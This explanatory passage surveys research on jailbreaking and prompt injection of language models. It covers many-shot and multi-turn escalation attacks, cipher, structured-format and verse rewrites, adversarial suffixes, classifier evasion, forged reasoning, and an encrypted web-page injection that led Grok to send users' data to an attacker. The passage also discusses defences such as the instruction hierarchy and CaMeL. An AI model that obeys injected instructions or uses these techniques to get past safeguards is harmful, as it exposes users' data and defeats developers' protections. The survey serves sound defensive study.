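| Examples (n) | P if C = 10 | P if C = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
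| 16 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% |

Doubling C moves every figure down one row, so the attacker needs four times as many examples to get the same result. Anil and colleagues found that refusal training raised C but did not reduce α, even when the training data included many-shot attacks. Such training could be enough for a model with a short context window, but it only delays the attack when the window is long. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α and needed fewer examples.

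Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, also follows power laws as the number of examples grows. This suggests that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. If so, suppressing that learning might damage an ability that users want. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law for the attack on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Changing the prompt worked better against many-shot jailbreaking than changing the model. Adding a written warning before and after a prompt with 205 examples cut the attack success rate on deception requests from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company briefed other developers before publishing and added some mitigations to its own systems. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding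 a single fixed example of safe behaviour, on the theory that harmful examples change a model's behaviour much as fine-tuning would.

One of the six disguises in Franco's tests used a few examples of this kind, and it rarely worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. This result is weak evidence about prompts with hundreds of examples, because short versions had already failed on Claude 2.0.

### Gradual escalation

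In a long conversation, the model's own answers make up much of the context that shifts its predictions. In an attack called Crescendo, the attacker begins with a harmless general question and then repeatedly asks the model to build on its last answer. Each step is small. In the text that models learn from, an assistant that has willingly discussed a subject for several turns seldom refuses the next request.

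Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, measured this with a mild test, getting Llama 2 70B to use a swear word. They first asked two questions about the history of swearing, then compared the probability that the reply to the final request would begin with "Sure" with the probability that it would begin with "I", which usually opened a refusal. The chance of compliance was 99.9% after both history questions, but 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when the final request mentioned the swear word directly instead of referring back to the model's answer, so in this case the model's own text helped the attacker more than an explicit request did.

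In the main test, the researchers used GPT-4 to run the attack automatically on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro, with 50 harmful requests and ten runs for each. GPT-4 also judged the replies and checked its own judgements, and the researchers reviewed the highest-scoring results by hand. The average success rate was 56.2% on GPT-4 and 82.6% on Gemini Pro. At least one run succeeded for 49 of the 50 requests on GPT-4 and for all 50 on Gemini Pro. The program removed refused questions from the conversation, so earlier refusals did not make later ones more likely.

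*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that many safety mechanisms work best when a single message makes the harmful intent explicit. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo on a model with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers. An automated judge still scored 54.2% of the attacks as successful, though such judges did not always apply the study's definition of success.

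Multi-turn attacks remain effective against more recent models, but estimates vary widely. *ICON* (2026) reports success rates of 97.0% on Claude 4.5, 96.5% on GPT-5.1 and 92.5% on Gemini 3 Pro for a new multi-turn method. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker broke Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one of five each. Three of these four successes came on the first turn, two of them through the same academic framing. Only GPT-5.2 refused at first, then complied after the attacker reframed the request. Fifteen conversations are too few to rank the models, but they show that an attack can succeed in a multi-turn test without needing more than one turn.

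### One fictional frame on eight services

In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, described a jailbreak called "Inception". The user asks a model to imagine a scenario, then a second scenario inside the first in which the model has no safety restrictions. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* lists eight affected services, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Meta and Mistral. Nearly identical wording worked on all of them. CERT/CC considered the jailbreak low in severity on its own but saw it as evidence of a systemic weakness.

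The note gives no success rates, so it shows that the frame could work on each service but not how reliably. The services were also not fully independent, since Microsoft's Copilot used OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. The note records DeepSeek as "not affected" but also lists it among the affected services. CERT/CC reported that various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the only vendor statement in the note is DeepSeek's, which describes no specific fix.

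A few months earlier, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) had described a jailbreak that used questions about a particular period in history. In the note, written by Cullen, OpenAI said it was constantly working to make its models more robust while keeping them useful. The person who reported this jailbreak later reported Inception, which also worked on ChatGPT.

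The models could share this weakness because they have similar architectures, learn from much of the same fiction, receive similar refusal training, or are all meant to be able to write stories. The Inception case does not show which of these is responsible. Architecture alone is unlikely to be the cause, since models of similar design differ in how easily they can be jailbroken. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than GPT-4 Turbo to handwritten prompts, though partly resistant to some automated attacks.

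The differences persist among newer models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The testers found many for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety classifiers and training may both account for some of the gap. Developers can therefore do a lot to reduce a weakness their models share, but until they do, an attacker who finds one effective frame may be able to use it on several companies' services.

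## Why does changing the format of a request get past refusal?

An attacker can also keep the meaning of a request but change its form, for example by writing it in a cipher or a rare language, or as a configuration file or a poem. Wu and colleagues call these prompt-rewriting attacks. Most of them depend on mismatched generalization, as the bookshop customer's question in Morse code did.

Suppose the bookshop blocks any message to its assistant that contains the phrase "who did it". A customer replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet and sends "Xip eje ju?". The filter compares characters, finds no match and lets the message through. The assistant saw this cipher many times in pre-training, so it can decode the question and may answer "Uif cvumfs eje ju" ("The butler did it"), which the customer can decode but a similar filter on replies would miss. A safety classifier is more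 flexible than a list of banned phrases, but it may also be unable to decode text that the main model can.

The assistant's own refusals can fail for a similar reason. "Cvumfs" is not a word, so the model receives it as several short tokens, and the encoded question shares few tokens with the questions in refusal training. The assistant will refuse only if its training connected refusal to the meaning of the question and not just to its usual wording.

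Let d be the probability that a model decodes a request, and r the probability that it refuses once it has. Ignoring any classifier, the attack succeeds with probability

P = d(1 − r).

With made-up values, this gives:

| Model | d | r | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.05 | 0.30 | 3.5% |
| Stronger model, same refusal training | 0.90 | 0.30 | 63% |
| Stronger model, refusal training that covers the cipher | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.8% |

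The weak model would look about as safe as the retrained one in a test, but only because it can't read the cipher.

### Ciphers and rare languages

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested decoding alone, using harmless text. The more capable models could decode simple substitutions such as the alphabet shift above, which is common in training text. On more complex ciphers, most models scored near zero even with worked examples in the prompt. The Bacon cipher is easy to work out by hand, but the models could not decode it, apparently because it is rare in training text and multiplies the number of tokens by almost eight.

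A change of format can get past refusal even when the model doesn't decode it reliably. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that draws words as pictures made of keyboard characters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognized characters drawn this way less than 25% of the time, yet the attack still got past their safeguards, perhaps because the models could infer the drawn words from the rest of the message.

Languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Swahili, create a similar gap without any code. A model can learn to converse in one of them from a small share of its training data, but nearly all of its refusal examples are in other languages. Rivasseau (2026) notes in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that refusal is often weaker in these rare languages.

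A developer could narrow the language gap by translating its refusal examples, because the number of languages is limited. Ciphers are harder to cover because there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to rearrange the alphabet alone, too many for a developer to train on each one. Rivasseau suggests training a classifier to detect hidden communication in general. Such a classifier would also flag harmless encoded text, so Rivasseau recommends against banning a user because of a flag alone.

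### Configuration files and code

Writing a request as a configuration file keeps the words readable but puts them in an unusual format. Suppose a customer sends the bookshop assistant an incomplete catalogue record, with the novel's title and author filled in and the culprit's name left blank. In the text the assistant learned from, a value normally follows a field label, and a refusal in the middle of a record is very rare. The request doesn't resemble the examples used to train the assistant to refuse, and its training to complete structured data also favors filling in the blank over refusing.

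In *StructTransform*, Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests in data formats such as JSON and in SQL, a language for querying databases. They allowed up to eight attempts at each request, or four on OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers. The simplest versions succeeded close to 90% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the attack success rate on o1 was 78%. They also had a language model invent new notations, which worked up to 97% of the time on Claude. Because the target models could learn these notations from the prompt, adding refusal examples for every existing format would not have been enough. All the target models date from 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

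Yoosuf and colleagues conclude that safety training relies mostly on token patterns and does not recognize harmful concepts. The first claim fits their results well, but the second is less certain, because researchers have observed that open models can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

The more recent *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applied known single-message attacks to 264 harmful requests and tested them on eight open-weight models. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.1% of the plain requests. Putting the requests inside structured layouts raised the rate to 32.8%, close to the 35.7% for role-play and similar templates. Encodings, small alterations to the text and direct commands to ignore the rules raised it only to between 12.0% and 14.9%.

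The low rate for encodings could mean that the models refused the requests or that they failed to decode them, and the benchmark cannot distinguish the two. Its judge also made many errors on a calibration set, where it flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. With that many false alarms, every rate in the benchmark would have been at least 37.9%. Some were lower, so the judge must have made fewer false alarms there, but how many fewer is unknown. The gap between layouts and encodings is large enough to be informative, although the judge may have been less accurate on some formats than on others.

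### Verse

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, November 2025) tested whether verse alone could get past refusal. The researchers wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each of which expressed a harmful request through imagery and ended with an explicit instruction. They sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies. Three judge models voted on every reply and rated 62% unsafe on average. The rate was 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0% for GPT-5 nano. The researchers had no matching set of prose requests, so the 62% does not show how much the verse contributed. They also call these poems their "top 20", which suggests they may have picked the most effective ones.

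Their larger experiment does have a comparison. They used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, and the share of unsafe replies rose from 8.1% to 43.1%. The increase differed greatly between companies:

| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

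The three judge models were also among the 25 models tested, which is not ideal, but human raters checked 600 replies and mostly agreed with the judges.

"Universal" is too strong for these results. More than 90% of the converted poems failed on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose. It is also unclear why the successful poems worked. The conversion added metaphor and imagery as well as line breaks and rhythm, so the models may have been responding more to indirect wording than to poetic form. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these effects.

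The same laboratory then tested 31 models on requests rewritten in other literary styles, including stream of consciousness and theological debate. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) reported an attack success rate of 3.8% for plain requests and about 55% for the rewritten ones. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate, at 16.7%. Each rewritten request also gave the model something to analyse or interpret, so competing objectives probably explain part of the increase.

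### Machine-found strings

Some attacks leave the request in plain words and add a string of tokens that looks like gibberish. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made this approach well known. The researchers used the internal calculations of open models to search automatically for endings, called adversarial suffixes, that made a harmful answer more likely. According to Wu and colleagues, suffixes optimized on several open models at once also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An attacker could therefore develop a suffix on models with public weights and use it on one with private weights.

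Such suffixes may work by weakening one of the model's refusal directions, since Wollschläger and colleagues later produced jailbreaks by optimizing suffixes to do this. A gap in decoding ability does not explain why they work, because they contain no hidden message to decode. Suffixes may transfer between models because models that learn from similar text and similar refusal examples end up with similar weaknesses.

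However, attacks do not transfer reliably between models. Maple and colleagues found that attacks optimized for one model or family did not always work well on their more varied set of models, and they could not always reproduce published success rates.

Automated search has since become a way to attack classifiers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches for text to place before a request so that a safety classifier lets the exchange through. They tried it with 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models, and Anthropic's deployed classifier failed to block 92% to 100% of the exchanges. The researchers suspect that the added text misleads the classifier while the main model ignores it. If so, the attack works because the two models interpret the same text differently, as they do with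 a cipher that only the main model can decode.

### Do more capable models become more exposed?

If refusal training stays the same while models get better at decoding, P = d(1 − r) predicts that attacks will succeed more often. The early evidence fits this prediction, since GPT-4 was easier to attack with Base64 than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Newer models keep getting better at decoding. Zhu and colleagues gave Claude models science questions under 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Rivasseau found that older and smaller models answered harmful requests in an unfamiliar cipher with gibberish or vague text, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers in all five attempts. In some model families, larger models also gave unsafe answers more often when requests were converted into poems. GPT-5 did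 so for 6.1% of the poems and GPT-5 nano for 1.5%, perhaps because the smaller model understood fewer of the metaphors.

But stronger models can also be better at refusing what they decode. In Rivasseau's tests, GPT-5.5 could communicate in the cipher but gave a harmful answer in only one of five attempts, unless Rivasseau combined the cipher with another jailbreak. Reasoning also helps, because models that reasoned in writing before answering first translated the request into plain English, and their refusal training then worked as usual. Rivasseau expects newer Claude models to be mostly safe from this attack because Anthropic stopped letting users switch reasoning off, starting with Fable 5. The model's reasoning does not help a separate classifier that sees only the encoded text.

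Classifiers can also learn to catch ciphers. In the tests with 25 biology prompts, Anthropic's classifier blocked nearly every exchange for most of the 28 jailbreaks. A few complex ciphers got past it between 52% and 92% of the time, though the models' answers were then much less accurate. Some of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's own bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, so the company may already have trained its classifier on them. This makes the result weaker evidence about ciphers Anthropic has never seen.

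Larger models did not appear more vulnerable overall in the MLCommons benchmark. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by an average of about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models and 7.6 points across all eight, which implies an increase close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. They may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asks for. These averages cover role-play and other attacks as well as encodings, and eight models are too few to establish whether larger models are more vulnerable.

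Capability raises d, but success rates have not risen with it everywhere, because some developers have also raised r. A model is likely to be most exposed when it has just learned to read a new form and its developer has not yet trained it to refuse harmful requests in that form.

### Encrypted instructions on a web page

A model that can run code can use it to decode a message. In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI described an attack on xAI's Grok that used a web page containing encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them (SC Media, *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts*, 2026). When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it decrypted the instructions and followed them, sending the user's chats and other personal data to an address the attacker controlled.

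The safeguards checked the page as text without running the decryption, so they found nothing harmful. Grok's own code tool then decrypted the instructions. According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, the researchers believe this made the instructions more credible than if someone had typed them into the chat. The researchers also used encryption in a direct request to Google's Gemini and obtained content that its filters normally block.

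Adversa told xAI about the attack in June, but it still worked on Grok when Adversa published its findings. By then it had become less successful on Gemini, and the researchers did not know whether Google had updated its filters, changed the model or both. The reports give no success rates, so they show that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked.

With a code tool, d can be close to 1 even for encryption that no model could decrypt on its own, if the attacker supplies the key. Checking the decrypted text before the model acts on it would address that part of the problem. But encryption explains only how the instructions got past the filters, not why Grok followed instructions from a web page it was supposed to summarise.

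## Why do models obey text they should only read?

The web page that hijacked Grok and the user's request to summarise it reached the model as tokens in one sequence. The model's input does not separate the speakers as a chat window does. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that even the reasoning many models write before they answer sits in the same sequence as the user's instructions and any page the model has fetched. People can tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech because the two arrive by different routes, but a model has only the text. If someone edits one of its earlier replies, it continues as if it had written the edited version.

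### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be prevented in a similar way.

The database remedy is called a parameterised query. When a visitor to the bookshop's website types in a title to look up its price, the website's program sends the database a command with a gap where the title belongs. The database works out what the command does and treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value to look for in its table, never as a command.

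A language model has no separate stage for interpreting commands. In David C's words, there is "only ever 'next token'". In his example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve the application. He thinks developers may never be able to prevent such attacks as completely as they prevent SQL injection. He prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on their behalf.

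The two cases also differ in how the system uses the data. A database can look up a title without interpreting it, but an assistant has to interpret an email to summarise it. Sometimes the assistant should also follow instructions in the text it reads, as when a user asks an agent to install a program by following the guide on its website.

### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

Role tags mark where each piece of text came from, much as a parameterised query keeps data separate from commands. The provider's software adds the tags, and if a user types the characters of a tag, the software can turn them into ordinary tokens instead of the reserved ones, so an outsider usually can't forge a tag. But unlike a parameterised query, role tags don't guarantee that the separation will be respected. Developers have so far relied mainly on training to make the model act on the tags.

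*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools such as a web browser. A model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that is consistent with the higher ones. For example, a car dealer's assistant should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but should refuse to sell a car for a dollar.

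A later OpenAI paper states the rule formally. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and go through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest. If C_i is the set of replies that role i's instructions allow, then

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if any replies remain, and B_i = B_(i−1) otherwise.

Suppose the bookshop's system prompt rules out every reply that reveals the novel's ending, and the customer asks for an answer in French. The remaining replies are in French and don't reveal the ending. If the assistant then reads a web page containing an instruction to reveal the ending, none of the remaining replies would follow it, so the instruction has no effect.

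The rule is less helpful if the page asks for something irrelevant, such as a soup recipe. A French reply can keep the secret and include a recipe, so the rule, taken literally, allows the instruction. Someone has to decide that the recipe is irrelevant to a customer who asks about a novel. Wallace and colleagues classed irrelevant instructions as conflicting ones and trained their model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing, which would also stop it from following the installation guide.

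Wallace and colleagues used two main kinds of training data. For compatible instructions, they split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, put the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For most conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. They then compared versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo with and without this training. The training improved robustness on every main test, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including jailbreaks. The trained version also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues still expected powerful attacks to succeed.

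Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a model that kept revising its attacks as GPT-5-Mini improved. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one attack in eight still worked. The model's score on a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

### Role confusion

Results like these show how often a model respects the ranking, but not how it identifies the role of a piece of text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (ICML 2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell examined the internal workings of open models and concluded that models identify roles largely by how the text sounds, even when the tag contradicts it.

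Their instrument was a set of *role probes*, classifiers that estimate a token's role from the model's activations. Ordinary conversations would have made poor training data, because text in user tags also tends to sound like a user, and a probe could learn either signal. So for each model, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put every passage inside each of five kinds of tag: system, user, reasoning, reply and tool. Since the words were identical, any consistent difference in the activations had to come from the tags. If h is the list of activations for one token, the probe gives role r the probability

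P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / ∑ exp(w_k · h + b_k), summed over all roles k,

where training sets the weights w and b. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the probability of the user role "Userness".

They first applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages averaged 3% and the model's replies 5%. Next they removed all the tags, and the reasoning still averaged 83%. Finally they put the whole conversation inside user tags, which labelled the reasoning as something the user had typed. The reasoning still averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

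That was one conversation on one model. A larger test, with 200 conversations and four models, put users' messages inside tool tags, as happens when a web page contains a command written in a user's voice. If the tags determined Userness, it would have dropped to almost zero.

| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Probability of tool role, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
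| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

These figures show that tags and style affect the activations in overlapping ways, and that style has the larger effect. They don't rule out that the activations still encode the real tag. The probes were trained on passages whose style was the same under every tag, so training did not penalize them for responding to style. A probe trained on text whose style doesn't match its tag might still recover the tag.

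According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models also learn to give more weight to text under privileged tags, both from deliberate training and from ordinary conversation logs. This creates a different danger, because software that mistakenly puts untrusted text under a privileged tag makes the model more likely to follow it.

### Forged reasoning

If style can stand in for a tag, an attacker might gain most by imitating the model's own reasoning, since a model normally acts on the conclusions of its reasoning without re-examining them. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding to each harmful request a passage that imitated the model's reasoning and concluded that the request was permissible. They made 313 requests to each of six OpenAI models and used a judge model to identify harmful replies. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0–4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded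 about 60% of the time on average, ranging from 17–52% on the GPT-5 models to more than 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models.

Forged reasoning also worked through web pages. The researchers asked agents to summarise 100 pages that contained a command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to 56–70%.

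The style of the forged passages mattered far more than the quality of their arguments. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%. But when a model rewrote the passages in ordinary prose with the same argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the original passages averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the rewritten passages. Across all 626 original and rewritten attempts, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

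Commands in a user's voice needed a different test because users don't share one style. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 framings for a single command to upload a file, many of which stated who was supposedly speaking. In 1,000 attempts on a gpt-oss-20b agent, success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Framings that claimed to come from the user tended to raise Userness, but Userness still predicted success in a regression that controlled for the claimed role. Each additional ten percentage points of Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

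The rewriting test is the best evidence that style causes the failures, because it changed the style and kept the argument. The forgeries also worked 74–92% of the time on models from three other companies. That makes it less likely that they exploited a habit particular to OpenAI's training, which had taught several of the tested models to reason about the company's safety policies in a distinctive style. The evidence that role confusion links style to obedience is less direct, because Ye and colleagues changed the text and observed the activations. A stronger test would change the role signal inside the model and leave the text alone.

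### Recognising a role or remembering an attack

A model can resist an injection in two ways. Suppose a web page tells the bookshop's agent to email its customer list to a stranger. The agent might ignore the command because web pages have no authority to give one, and it should then ignore any other command on the page too. Or it might recognise the theft because it saw many similar ones in training. In that case, an attacker could get past it with new wording or a request that looks innocent.

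Ye and colleagues call these *role perception* and *attack memorization*, and argue that current models rely on memorization. This would explain why models do well on fixed sets of attacks but often fail against attackers who adapt, as in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). In June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. The models seemed to have learned to rely less on text that resembles reasoning, including their own. If so, their written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what they will do.

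Google DeepMind has since built a test that separates the two more cleanly. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 100 scenarios in which the injected command was harmless but unrelated to the user's request, so knowing which actions are dangerous didn't help a model. In one, the attack had to trick an agent that was booking a tutoring session into recording someone's blood pressure. A group of AI agents revised the injected text, with up to 320 tries per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model tested, resisted in 66% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10%, and each of three open-weight models in 1%.

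Even the best model often followed text it should only have read. But the difference between 10% and 66% within one company's models suggests that this tendency is not a fixed property of language models. Part of Argon's score may still come from memorization, since a model can learn what injections usually look like as well as what instructions they usually contain. The researchers had also switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model.

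Ye and colleagues probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and leave open whether larger ones behave the same way. They don't know whether role confusion explains other types of attack, or what kind of training or design would keep roles separate inside a model. They also suggest detecting an injection before the model replies by comparing the probe's reading with the true tag, which is possible because the software knows where each piece of text came from.

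### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has run the largest public contests in attacking AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest devoted to indirect injection.

| | 2025 competition | Successor |
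|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |

In both, a little over 3% of attempts succeeded, and every model sometimes failed. The first study reports a higher overall rate, 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. By that measure, the rate was 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct attacks. We would expect this gap if models have trouble treating tool output as data, but the comparison was not controlled, because participants chose their own methods and the two kinds of attack covered different mixes of goals.

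The successor set attackers a harder task, because in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. But participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even on Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

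Dziemian and colleagues then tested whether attacks that had worked on one model also worked on others. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on other models, but none that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers suspect a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. Fake reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies they identified, but at 4.3% it was only slightly above the average, so the contest gives Ye and colleagues modest support at most.

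Gray Swan has continued the contest, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and has added a bug bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks collected in the contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but old attacks are a weak test of a new model. Willison (2026) was also cautious about a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts had failed. He thought that training had made injections much harder, but still advised against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. If the attempts had been independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate of similar attempts below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence, but this limit would not apply to a more skilled attacker.

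### Separating the plan from the data

Developers can also plan for injections that fool the model by limiting the harm they can do. David C recommends using safeguards in ordinary code for this, and cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to private files.

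The rule is safe but restrictive, since people want assistants that can read an email and then do something about it. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, tries to allow this. It uses two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how a privileged model writes a Python program from the user's request, and a quarantined model handles the untrusted text. Imagine that the bookshop's owner asks an assistant to send a colleague, Ana, the delivery date from the wholesaler's latest email. The program might have three steps:

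1. Fetch the latest email from the wholesaler.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the delivery date.
3. Send the date to Ana.

If the email contains a command to send the customer list to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to obey it. But that model has no tools, and the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email, so no step in the program sends the customer list anywhere.

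A fixed program is not enough when untrusted text supplies the details of an action. If the owner had asked the assistant to send an invoice to the address given in the email, the attacker could have substituted another address. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. A policy could forbid sending invoices to an address that came from an email.

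Ordinary code enforces the protection, so it holds however persuasive the injected text is. Untrusted text cannot add a step to the program or get a value past a policy that forbids it. But the design doesn't guarantee that the information the assistant passes on is true. A malicious email can still make the quarantined model return the wrong delivery date, which the assistant will send to Ana. Developers also have to write suitable policies. The design does not prevent jailbreaks, because it treats the user's request as trusted.

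On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted injections, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes agents' task performance with CaMeL as comparable to their performance without it, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness and expects the loss to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Better planning won't help when the steps depend on untrusted text, because the privileged model has to write its program before that text is read. For example, an agent can't plan the steps in an installation guide until it has read the guide. For such tasks, a developer has to let untrusted text influence the plan, ask the user to approve the steps, or leave the work to a person.

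## What changes when several AI agents share context?

CaMeL lets untrusted text reach a tool only as a value that an interpreter has checked. Many multi-agent systems have no such safeguard. In a typical design, an *orchestrator* agent divides a task among subagents. Each subagent has its own context window, and its report enters the orchestrator's context as text. Agents also exchange text through files in a shared workspace. Some save notes or settings to files that the software loads into the context at the start of every session.

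Suppose the bookshop has one agent that reads suppliers' emails and another that makes payments. A stranger's email tells any AI system reading it to pay an invoice into a new account. If the first agent passes this on, the payments agent gets a short, businesslike request from another agent, with no sign that a stranger wrote it. The payments agent is also designed to carry out other agents' requests. Role tags help little here, because there is usually no tag for messages from other agents, so they arrive under a tag meant for something else. Ye and colleagues also found that models identify the source of a message largely by its style.

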